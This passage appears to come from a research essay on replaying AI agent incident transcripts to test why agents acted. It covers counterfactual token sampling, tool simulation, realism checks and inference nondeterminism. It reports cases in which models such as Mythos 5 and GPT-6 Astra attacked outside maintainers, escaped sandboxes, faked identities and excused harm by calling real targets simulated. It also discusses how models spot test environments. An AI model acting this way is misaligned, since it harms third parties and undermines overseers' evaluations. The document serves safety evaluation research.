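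A change early in a run can also look important because resampling an early step redraws every later step, including the one that decided the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step whose measured effect is still distinguishable from zero. Resampling from any later step no longer prevents the failure.

### What this one run would have done

The bounds can leave a wide range for a single run, and some researchers try to eliminate that range by reusing the run's random draws. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) distinguish what a model tends to write after an intervention from what a particular text would have been, given the same random draws, if the intervention had already been in place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that answering the second question requires exact replay with shared randomness,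 whereas a claim about rates needs only repeated runs and a suitable control.

The usual method is the Gumbel-max model. For each possible next token *i*, the software draws a random number *G*ᵢ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and chooses the token with the largest value of

log *p*ᵢ + *G*ᵢ

This method selects each token with exactly its probability *p*ᵢ. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) used it to ask what would have happened in a recorded case under different decisions, keeping the random numbers and changing only the probabilities.

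Suppose the refund agent is about to write "decline", "approve" or "ask", and removing the frequent-returner flag changes the probabilities of these words. Two recorded runs, A and B, used different random numbers but both ended in "decline".

| | Decline | Approve | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the flag | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability without it | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Run A: random numbers | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
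| Run A: total with the flag | **−0.11** | −0.30 | −2.50 |
| Run A: total without it | −0.80 | **0.21** | −1.81 |
| Run B: random numbers | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Run B: total with the flag | **0.99** | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Run B: total without it | **0.30** | −0.49 | −1.31 |

Without the flag, run A would have ended in approval and run B would still have ended in refusal. Under the model, exactly half of all runs that end in "decline" would have changed, which equals Tian and Pearl's lower bound, (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. This follows from what Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability: the choice switches to another token only if that token has become more likely relative to the original one.

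Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied the method to whole passages by storing the state of the random number generator at every token. Reusing the original seed is not enough, because an edit that changes the number of tokens shifts the random numbers to different positions. An agent's tools can be random too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states from 24 points in a test environment. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 or 20 of the 24 cases, depending on how often tools were set to fail, because the saved state omitted the position in the random sequence.

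The more basic problem is that other ways of drawing tokens give the same probabilities but different answers. For example, software could list the tokens from most to least likely, assign each an interval between 0 and 1 as long as its probability, and draw a single random number. With the flag, "decline" comes first and covers 0 to 0.6. Without it, "approve" covers 0 to 0.5 and "decline" covers 0.5 to 0.8. Of the draws that originally gave "decline", only those between 0.5 and 0.6 still do, so five in six refusals would have changed, instead of half.

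No number of replays can show which answer is right, because both methods produce the same rates with the flag and the same rates without it. Oberst and Sontag give a similar example with four outcomes and conclude that data cannot test the assumption. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing the method that gives the least variable estimates, which is sensible but doesn't show which answer is true.

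A company that runs its own model can look up which method its software used and determine what the software would have done with the same random numbers. But the difference between half and five sixths comes from the order of a list, which has little to do with why the agent refused. Outsiders usually have no record of the random numbers used for a hosted model. Ravfogel and colleagues infer random numbers that could have produced the observed text, which gives a range of possible counterfactuals.

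There may also be no fact about what "the same run" would have done. Tian and Pearl interpret their probabilities by assuming that hidden differences between cases, such as patients' genes, stay constant, and they warn that this assumption fails for intrinsically random systems. If every token in the edited context were a new random draw, the probability that an Opus 4.7 run would have refrained after seeing the banner would be 77%, the share of all banner replays in which it refrained. This is within the earlier range of 67% to 100%, so the lower bound of two-thirds holds either way.

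Fixed noise also favours repeating the original token, even if its meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In another scene, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the noise makes option 2 more likely, even though the agent chose caution before. The paper's method carries over the kind of action instead, so it would favour the cautious options. Someone has to decide what counts as the same kind of action, just as investigators do when they define the action for a baseline.

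*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) extended the approach to an agent that acts on an outside system. An operator asks for a mobile network configuration, the agent sets it up, the network returns measurements, and the agent writes a report. The method estimates what the report would have been if the operator had asked for something else. It reuses the agent's known random numbers, infers the network's hidden conditions from the recorded measurements, and runs the new request through a simplified simulator under those conditions.

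In 100 test cases, a judge model compared the estimates with the reference answer. It picked this method's report in 92 cases, a fresh run on the full network in 8, and a simulator run that ignored the recorded episode in none. The method can also produce a set of reports that has a high probability of containing an acceptable one. The conference version, *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, adds a drone navigation task.

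The reference answer in the network tests came from rerunning the emulated network with the new request and the same random seed. The 92% therefore shows that the method recovers the fixed-noise answer well, but not that fixed noise is the right way to define what would have happened. The guarantee depends on that definition too. The agent also acts only once before its report, which is much simpler than a security incident with hundreds of decisions.

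### Matching results to conclusions

For most investigations, the bounds and a paired edit will be more useful than a fixed-noise replay. The following conclusions assume enough replays to tell the rates apart.

| Result of the replays | Strongest justified statement about the reason |
|---|---|
| Removing the evidence for the reason lowers the rate, and a neutral edit doesn't | The evidence made the action more likely here. At least (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ of the runs that acted depended on it |
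| The rate falls, but the edit also gives an order, a warning or a hint of a test | Something in the edit reduced the action. The stated reason is one candidate |
| A high rate stays high, and the agent accepts the edit | The action seldom depended on the reason, which may still have been enough on its own |
| A middling rate stays the same, and the agent accepts the edit | The reason had no detectable average effect. Some runs may still have depended on it if others moved the opposite way |
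| The rate stays the same, and the agent ignores or disbelieves the edit | None. The edit did not test the reason |
| Neither of two single edits lowers the rate, but both together do | Either ground is enough. If only one was in the recorded context, the other was a replacement |
| Either of two single edits removes most of the action | Both grounds were usually needed, and neither was enough alone |
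| The action remains common after investigators remove every other known ground | The reason is enough in that context, though it may not have been necessary in the recorded run |
| The action disappears when investigators repeat the run with the same random draws | This run would have gone differently, given the assumed way of drawing tokens |

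## What happens when the replay leaves the recorded path

Suppose that in one replay, instead of refusing, the refund agent asks for the customer's purchase history, which the original agent never looked at. The log has no result for that call, so investigators have to get one from somewhere else to continue the replay.

The problem is worst when an edit changes the agent's course, because the replay then needs results that aren't in the record. An agent that ignores the edit mostly stays on the recorded path and can read genuine results. The edited replays may therefore contain far more invented material than the baseline, which could account for some of the difference between them. Investigators can avoid this by generating results the same way for both sets, even where the record has a genuine one.

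### How quickly two runs separate

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of divergence in an agent that browsed live websites. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, chose each action from a list of those available on the page. The researchers removed the valid action it had chosen, ran the agent again, and compared the new run with the original.

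| Steps after the change | Both runs choose the same action | Word overlap between their pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 |

The overlap is the number of words found on both pages divided by the number found on at least one of them. For two pages of equal length, 0.52 means that about two-thirds of each page's words also appear on the other. Pages on one site share menus and footers, so the runs may still have been far apart, but the researchers' phrase "entirely different parts of the website" seems a little strong. The first column matters more for replay. One step after the change, a log of the original run could have supplied results for at most 28% of the agent's calls.

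Removing the chosen action forces the agent off its path, so a gentler edit would probably cause less divergence. The study also has no unedited reruns for comparison. Live pages change and model outputs vary, so some of these runs would have diverged even without the edit.

### Four ways to continue

| Option | What it can measure | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one step | How likely the next action is, with no invented results | Misses decisions that take several steps, and any later change of mind |
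| Reuse stored results | Whether the agent persists while its calls match the record | Has no result for a new call, or returns one that is out of date |
| Restart a snapshot | What a new action really leads to | Leaves out outside systems, and may restore the wrong state unnoticed |
| Let a model simulate the tools | Behaviour on any path, over many steps, without real harm | Results may be wrong, inconsistent or recognisably fake |

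Stored results can mislead the agent even when its call matches one in the log. If the replayed refund agent pays the customer and then looks up the order to confirm, the log returns the order as it stood before the payment. The agent may conclude that the payment failed and pay again.

Snapshots avoid this, and restoring them is usually fast. In *RippleCP* (2026), which tests checkpoints for coding agents, restoring the files and the state visible to the agent took about 10 seconds on average, so the restores for a thousand replays would take under three hours. Checking that the restored state is correct is harder. *ReplayRCA* re-executes every recorded action from the start and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte before changing anything. This works only if the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way.

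Few other methods check this thoroughly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that *Causal Agent Replay* doesn't report how often its replays reproduce the recorded actions, and that REFLECT doesn't say how it restores the earlier state. In another study, researchers rebuilt an environment at 590 compaction points. They verified that they had followed the same recipe each time, but not that the rebuilt environment was in the same state.

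### How a model stands in for the tools

AISI and Anthropic could not let a model attack a real maintainer or package registry again, so they used simulated tool results for longer replays. AISI used an internal version of Petri, a program in which one model, called the auditor, tests another. When the tested model calls a tool, the auditor writes what the tool might have returned. In the incident replays, the auditor had no internet access and drew on the original transcripts. Anthropic had a Claude model write the tool results for its multi-turn replays.

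The auditor has to keep its invented details consistent, including file sizes, timestamps and the hashes of files that don't exist. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe how AISI improved this consistency by giving the auditor tools to compute things it tended to get wrong, such as hashes, and warning it about its common mistakes. AISI also told the auditor to go back and write a better result whenever the tested model spotted an error. These rollbacks make the finished run more convincing but remove some of the evidence that the model spotted errors, so investigators should report how many rollbacks there were.

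The auditor controls how difficult the simulated environment is, as well as how realistic it is. Many of GPT-6 Astra's attacks in this evaluation ended when it couldn't get past a simulated CAPTCHA or find a disposable email address. A more lenient auditor would probably have recorded more completed attacks by the same model.

Replies from people raise the same problem. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had attacked most often, it asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Whatever it asked, it received a standard reply to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission. An investigator who replayed an incident with that reply could give the agent a reason for acting that the original agent never had, namely that the operator had approved it.

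Different simulators can also give different results. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Repeating part of an investigation with a second simulator would show how much the results depend on the choice of simulator. Researchers can also test simulators directly, as *EnvSimBench* (2026) does with 400 examples from 167 environments. Each example pairs a starting state and an action with what actually happened next.

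### Making simulated results more convincing

The best results on realism so far come from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff and had a newer model continue them with simulated tools. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that it could copy results for identical calls and adapt them for similar ones
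- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where harmless commands could really run
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Williams and colleagues measured realism by showing a model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking which was real. The model mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help, about the rate expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so a different model might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 misses. They also note that the original run helps less once the new model takes a very different path, which is when help is most needed.

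The same study shows how much a poor environment can matter. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the researchers predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by having it continue conversations from an earlier model. Their worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21. They then separated the error that came from using another model's conversations from the error that came from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. (They suspect that most of the environment's error came from a difference in how they sampled the model, which they have since fixed, and not from the simulated tools.)

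Inventing a whole scenario is harder than continuing a real one. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Petri's auditor write several versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticised each version for giving away the test, the auditor revised it, and another copy chose the most realistic version. The researchers then asked the tested model to compare complete simulated transcripts with unrelated real ones.

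| Tested model | Simulated transcript judged more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Even after the improvement, all four models could usually detect the difference. The two studies used different tests, but the gap between 7% and 49.5% suggests that a genuine history helps considerably, and a transcript replay already has one.

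Making a scenario more realistic can also remove what it was meant to test. The revised scenarios drifted from their original purpose, especially when GPT-5.5 was the critic. Only about 9% of its critiques took that purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. The risk is greater in an incident replay, because real events can look contrived. For example, Opus 4.7 was misled by a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and a critic might well object to that coincidence.

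### What gives a simulation away

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) lists some details that gave away a simulation in which agents looked after a crew. Equipment readings were zero at the start because nothing had run yet, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Sensor timestamps also counted up from zero. After the researchers fixed these problems, words such as "simulation" appeared in the written reports of only three of 672 episodes. That is encouraging, but an agent can suspect it is in a simulation without reporting it.

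GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case in the incident studies. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs in AISI's wider evaluation of 100 invented scenarios, it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and every other model in fewer than 10%. GPT-6 Astra also raised the possibility far more often than other models in the replays of the real incident, so AISI moved the model's results from those replays to an appendix.

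Some of the agent's suspicions were correct, such as when it found a bug in the code of a simulated CAPTCHA. Others were wrong. It called a 64-character hash synthetic, claiming it had only 63 characters. Souly and colleagues also found that their graders missed some of the agent's statements of suspicion when reading whole transcripts, so they had the graders assess each message separately. A low measured rate of simulation awareness may therefore be partly due to graders missing it.

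In 9% of AISI's incident replays, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated. Such doubts can't explain why it persisted with all 16 clarifications in place, because it attacked in all 25 of those replays, including any in which it raised no such doubt. Setting aside the runs that contain these doubts wouldn't work for GPT-6 Astra, because that would remove 89% of its runs, and the few left might be unusual in other ways.

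### When the excuse is true

Mythos 5's stated reason, that its targets were simulated, was false during the incidents but is true in a replay with simulated tools. A model that notices the simulation has good grounds for saying so. A replay meant to test whether the belief caused the attack therefore also gives the model new evidence for that belief.

Simulated results can hide an effect. Suppose investigators add evidence that the internet is real, but the simulated results that follow look fake. The model may discount the evidence and carry on, and the investigators would wrongly conclude that its belief made no difference. Anthropic's finding that signs of a real network didn't change Mythos 5's behaviour is open to this objection, since those replays ran for five turns.

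The objection probably doesn't overturn the finding. The added evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote, and the more explicit line about the public internet changed what it did, so some edits still had an effect despite the simulated results. The model also usually went ahead in single-turn replays, where it had no simulated result to read before deciding. Investigators can check for the problem in any long replay by counting the first action after the edit separately from later actions.

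One of AISI's replies to the wider difficulty is that an attack outside the permitted scope breaks the model's instructions whether or not the target is real. This is correct, and such an attack is enough to show that a model doesn't reliably follow instructions. But it doesn't show whether the model would have attacked people it believed were real.

AISI also replies that models say they are in a simulation even when they aren't. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the real incidents, along with OpenAI's report that 0.76% of its internal traffic contained such reasoning. They conclude that the statement alone is weak evidence of a simulation, and that evaluators should take misbehaviour seriously even when the model says it is in one.

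OpenAI's figure doesn't support AISI's conclusion very well. If a model made the statement in 89% of simulated runs and 0.76% of real ones, the statement would be about 117 times as likely in a simulation, which would make it strong evidence of one. (The two percentages come from different settings and may count different things.) The incidents support the conclusion much better. Mythos 5 usually reasoned as if it were in a simulation even when it was on the real internet, so when it says during a hacking exercise that it is in a simulation, that is little evidence that it is.

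GPT-6 Astra's inconsistency also suggests that the excuse didn't control its behaviour. Within a single run, it often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had described as probably real. It often wrote that it should treat the environment as real either way, but this didn't reliably stop it from attacking.

Anthropic is more cautious about its own simulations. It accepts that if the auditor reveals the simulation, for instance through messages from supposed humans that read like a model's writing, the model is justified in inferring that the setting is simulated, and its behaviour is less worrying. But Anthropic is concerned when the model then reasons that harmful actions are acceptable because the setting is simulated. This concerns it even when the setting really is simulated, since models may not be able to tell simulated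 settings from real ones.

AISI's recommendation makes sense for deciding how far to trust a model, because a model that behaves badly in simulations is dangerous if it sometimes mistakes reality for one. Anthropic's caution is more useful for explaining why a model acted, because a simulated run can't show whether the model attacked only because it recognized the simulation or would have attacked anyway.

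Investigators can still test other reasons when a model recognises the simulation. Souly and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-6 Astra's instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios where it had attacked most, its attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The tools were simulated with and without the added sentence, so recognising the simulation can't have been enough by itself to cause most of these attacks.

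If models misbehave in simulations mainly because they recognise that they are simulations, making the simulations more convincing should reduce the misbehaviour. In experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models when the scenarios were more realistic, and fell only for GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the more realistic scenarios also made harmful requests subtler, which alone could have led models to comply.

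AISI also told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report back. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that he was simulated, while the other models often concluded that he was real. The evidence they gathered was simulated, so AISI says it is unclear what a reasonable investigator would have concluded. The comparison is still informative because the other models faced the same difficulty and often reached a different answer. A replay with real tools on an isolated network would be a fairer test, since a certificate check, for example, would return a genuine result.

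### The influence of the retained past

A replay restores the agent's earlier actions along with the evidence. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 starts with a fake account already open, a misleading report posted on the maintainer's project and an attack on its list of next steps. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the misbehaviour in its own replays may be the model continuing what the transcript shows it doing. The fading effect of reminders also suggests this.

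This is fine when the aim is to explain the incident, because the original agent had the same past. It becomes a flaw when someone uses the replay rate to measure the model's general character. That could be misleading because the rate can depend heavily on where the replay starts. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every single-turn replay when Anthropic placed it at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, but it almost never declined at the point where the internal research model began acting against its target's neighbours.

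Forking earlier helps to separate the effects of an agent's past actions from those of its current situation. Mythos 5 had done nothing harmful by action 58, yet it left its sandbox more often in replays from there than in replays from the point where it committed to its plan. So it didn't need a harmful past to behave this way. But it already had a route to the internet and instructions to break into something, and varying those would require a new scenario.

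### Starting from scratch

A fresh scenario gives the model a similar task with none of the original agent's actions in its context. In Anthropic's version of the hacking exercise, the only solution lies outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. AISI's 100 scenarios open with summaries of failed attempts that never suggest attacking an outside project, so the model sees earlier failures but no harmful behavior.

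| Model | Takes a severely harmful action (Anthropic, 150 runs) | Tries to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate in both sets of scenarios, which is good evidence that its behaviour in the incidents wasn't just a product of two unusual transcripts. The other models' rates are much less certain, partly because Anthropic counts more kinds of action than AISI does, including faking an identity or deceiving someone. With 150 runs per model, Anthropic's figures of 31% and 33% are too close to rank Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI's 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of that model's 200 runs reached the context limit before the turn limit.

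When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in AISI's scenarios, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Making the simulated website easier to attack would therefore probably raise Mythos 5's 60% rate more than the other models' rates.

AISI checked whether the invented summaries were responsible by testing GPT-6 Astra in scenarios without them. The model still took a range of unsanctioned actions, so the summaries weren't necessary for that behavior. The test doesn't show how much they contributed, because the researchers had chosen scenarios in which GPT-5.6 Sol often misbehaved.

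Fresh scenarios can also show whether an excuse recurs. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm in Anthropic's exercise, it had described something as fake. In 76% of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. That resembles its claim in the AISI incident that real people were "personas". This pattern doesn't show that the excuse caused the harm, because a model that has already decided to attack may look for an excuse.

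Results from one scenario may not carry over to another. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across its replications, but the published chart for its sandbox escape test shows Sonnet 4.6 trying to escape in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. Anthropic also built a simplified version of another 2026 incident, in which OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's production models attacked in that scenario, so on that test alone Mythos 5 would have looked as safe as the rest. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

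## Why the same input can give a different output

A model may give a different output for the same input, even with a complete record and real tools. Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software samples each token at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness by making the software always choose the highest-scoring token, but repeated runs often still differ.

### From a rounding error to a different text

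The variation that remains at temperature zero starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models compute in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. BF16 can represent 1 and about 1.0078, but nothing in between. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

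The order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch and divides the work in whatever way is fastest for that batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in its batch, two processors share it and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). In a batch of four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right. The refund agent's request can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight.

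Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, found that a language model's output for the same input can vary with what else is in the batch, which users can't control. The same calculation on the same batch normally gives exactly the same result. The paper rejects, for language models, the common explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

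These tiny differences change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero, the first run outputs "know" and the second outputs "have", and the text after that word can differ too.

Near-ties are rare at any one token but hard to avoid in a long text. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that at about 1% of positions the leading token was at most about 11% more likely than the runner-up. Moving to another type of GPU, the processor that runs the model, typically changed the gap between the two scores by enough to reverse some of these. If each token has a chance *p* of flipping, the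 chance that a text of *L* tokens diverges is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If *p* is 0.3%, roughly what their BF16 figures imply, the formula gives 45% for 200 tokens and 95% for 1,000. It treats the positions as independent, and its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates.

### How often runs diverge at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

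Other studies deliberately changed the hardware, the numerical precision or the batch:

| Test at temperature zero | What varied | Problems or pairs of runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues: a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics problems, in BF16 | GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, in 12 combinations | Over 90% |
| The same test in FP32, a 32-bit format | The same | 2.2% |
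| Cooper and colleagues: three small models on four benchmarks, in BF16 | GPU type, with three types | 31% to 100%, depending on the model and benchmark |
| The same models and benchmarks on one type of GPU | Which requests shared a batch | 0% to 25% |

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. This routing is another possible source of variation, because a rounding difference could change which experts are chosen when their scores are almost equal, just as it can change which token is chosen. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) also note in *Vosti* that some designs limit how many tokens an expert can accept, so other users' tokens can affect the calculation. Exact repetition is still possible with routing. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is a mixture of experts, and all 1,000 answers were identical once Thinking Machines Lab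 fixed the order of the additions.

Replaying a transcript can change the rounding. The model originally wrote its reasoning one token at a time, whereas a replay usually reads the finished text in large blocks. Qin and colleagues compared the scores from these two methods for identical text on a single GPU. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B in the ordinary mode of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the scores matched exactly at only 53 of 384 positions.

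In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a benchmark of 500 software bugs. They tested three models with two agent programs at two temperatures, repeating each combination ten times. At temperature 0, one agent based on Qwen3-32B still solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across the ten repetitions. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 moved the typical first difference between two runs only from token 5 to token 56.

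In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Some of the variation in such tests may come from the tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a way to exclude this variation by using ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input.

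Runs that diverge can still end with the same result. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) covers clinical agents that repeated identical tasks five times. In 38 sets of five runs, the agents placed different medical orders but received the same pass-or-fail verdict every time, and in 36 of those sets the verdict was a failure. An investigator who counted only failures would have called these agents consistent despite their different orders.

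### Making a run repeatable

The main remedy is batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one type of calculation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds the numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. These kernels made the 1,000 Feynman answers identical. They are slower because the server can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after some optimisation.

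The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. Zhao and colleagues found that a server could produce up to 74% less text. Their system keeps most of the fast kernels and pads every batch to a fixed size while the model is writing, which raised output by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one request that required exact repetition to ten ordinary ones cut the server's output by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. A company with millions of users has good reason to avoid this slowdown, but investigators running a few thousand replays on their own machines can usually accept it.

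Both vLLM and SGLang offer deterministic modes. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation, its mode is in beta and works on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and the tested models include DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen3 models. Qin and colleagues found that vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, but neither program's mode passed every test on Gemma 3 4B, so it's worth testing the mode on the specific model before relying on it. The group's own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes.

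These modes don't guarantee the same output on different hardware. Computing in FP32 removes most of the differences, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that fix the order of additions on three types of GPU for the layers that do most of the arithmetic. With these kernels, outputs still diverged on only one problem in all their tests.

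To repeat a run that used sampling, investigators also need its random draws. Software generates these from a starting number called a seed, so the log must include the seed for every request the agent made. With vLLM's deterministic mode and a fixed seed, the same request gives the same output even at a temperature of 0.7. Without such a mode, the seed reproduces the draws, but rounding differences can still change which token a draw selects.

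Users of hosted models have less control. OpenAI offers a seed setting meant to make outputs repeatable, but doesn't guarantee it. It also provides a fingerprint that changes when the company updates its serving setup. Microsoft warns that outputs can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that requests allowing longer outputs are generally less repeatable. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*, the company's newer interface doesn't accept a seed. Anthropic's public interface rejects any temperature other than the default for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so outsiders can't switch sampling off for these models.

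### Estimating a rate without repeating the run

Investigators may never reproduce the recorded run word for word, but they can still estimate how often the action occurs if their replays sample from the same distribution as the original software. Rounding adds little error to this estimate when the model is sampling. For example, if the refund agent has a 50% chance of writing "decline" and a 50% chance of writing "approve", the typical score change that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPU types in BF16 would shift these to about 52% and 48%. At temperature zero, the same change could switch the agent from always declining to always approving.

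At temperature zero, accuracy averaged over many questions is fairly stable even when individual answers differ. In Yuan and colleagues' test, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged in BF16, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy on the same problems across the 12 configurations was only about one percentage point. In *MemCode* (2026), accuracy stayed within a range of 0.84 points across six runs of 1,540 questions through a hosted GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero.

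A single fork point has no other questions to average over. If the refund agent ran at temperature zero and its decision was nearly tied, its refusal rate would depend on the mix of batches on the shop's server. The agent might refuse 60% of the time there, but always or never on an investigator's idle machine, where every batch is the same. Replaying in batches of varying size would at least reveal that the decision depends on the batch.

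Different sampling settings can change the rate far more than rounding does. For DeepSWE-preview with one agent program, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a success rate of 31.4% at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2, a larger model, showed no significant difference between temperatures of 0.2 and zero. So an investigator who sets the temperature to zero to get cleaner results may get the wrong rate, possibly by a wide margin.

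Numerical precision and serving software can also change the output. Some providers compress a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits, which can shift its choices consistently in one direction, so more replays won't remove the error. Serving software can change the input without anyone noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the problems appeared to diverge between GPUs for this reason alone. In a replay run weeks after an incident, every prompt would have the wrong date unless someone corrected it. A date can affect an agent's reasoning. Mythos 5, for example, took the year 2026 as a sign of staging.

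### Checking the replay against ordinary steps

Investigators can test whether their replays match the original software on steps where nothing unusual happened. At each step, they resample the next action several times and note the most common one. If the replays match, the recorded agent should have chosen the most common action about as often across these steps as the replays predict.

The refund shop picks 200 steps at random from everyday transcripts made with the same model and settings as the incident. It avoids the incident's own transcript, which it is studying only because of how that run ended. It resamples each step 40 times, using the first 20 replays to find the most common action and the other 20 to measure its share. (Using the same replays for both would make the share look too high.) If that share is *p*ᵢ at step *i*, the expected number of matches and its standard deviation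 are

expected matches = Σ *p*ᵢ

standard deviation = √( Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) )

The shop has mistakenly set the replay temperature to 0.5, although its agent runs at 1. After seeing the first result, the shop corrects the temperature and repeats the test.

| Steps, grouped by how often the first replays agreed | Predicted matches at 0.5 | Matches in the record | Predicted matches at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
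| 100 steps with near-total agreement | 95 | 80 | 81 |
| 60 steps with a clear favourite | 45 | 37 | 38 |
| 40 steps with an even split | 20 | 20 | 20 |
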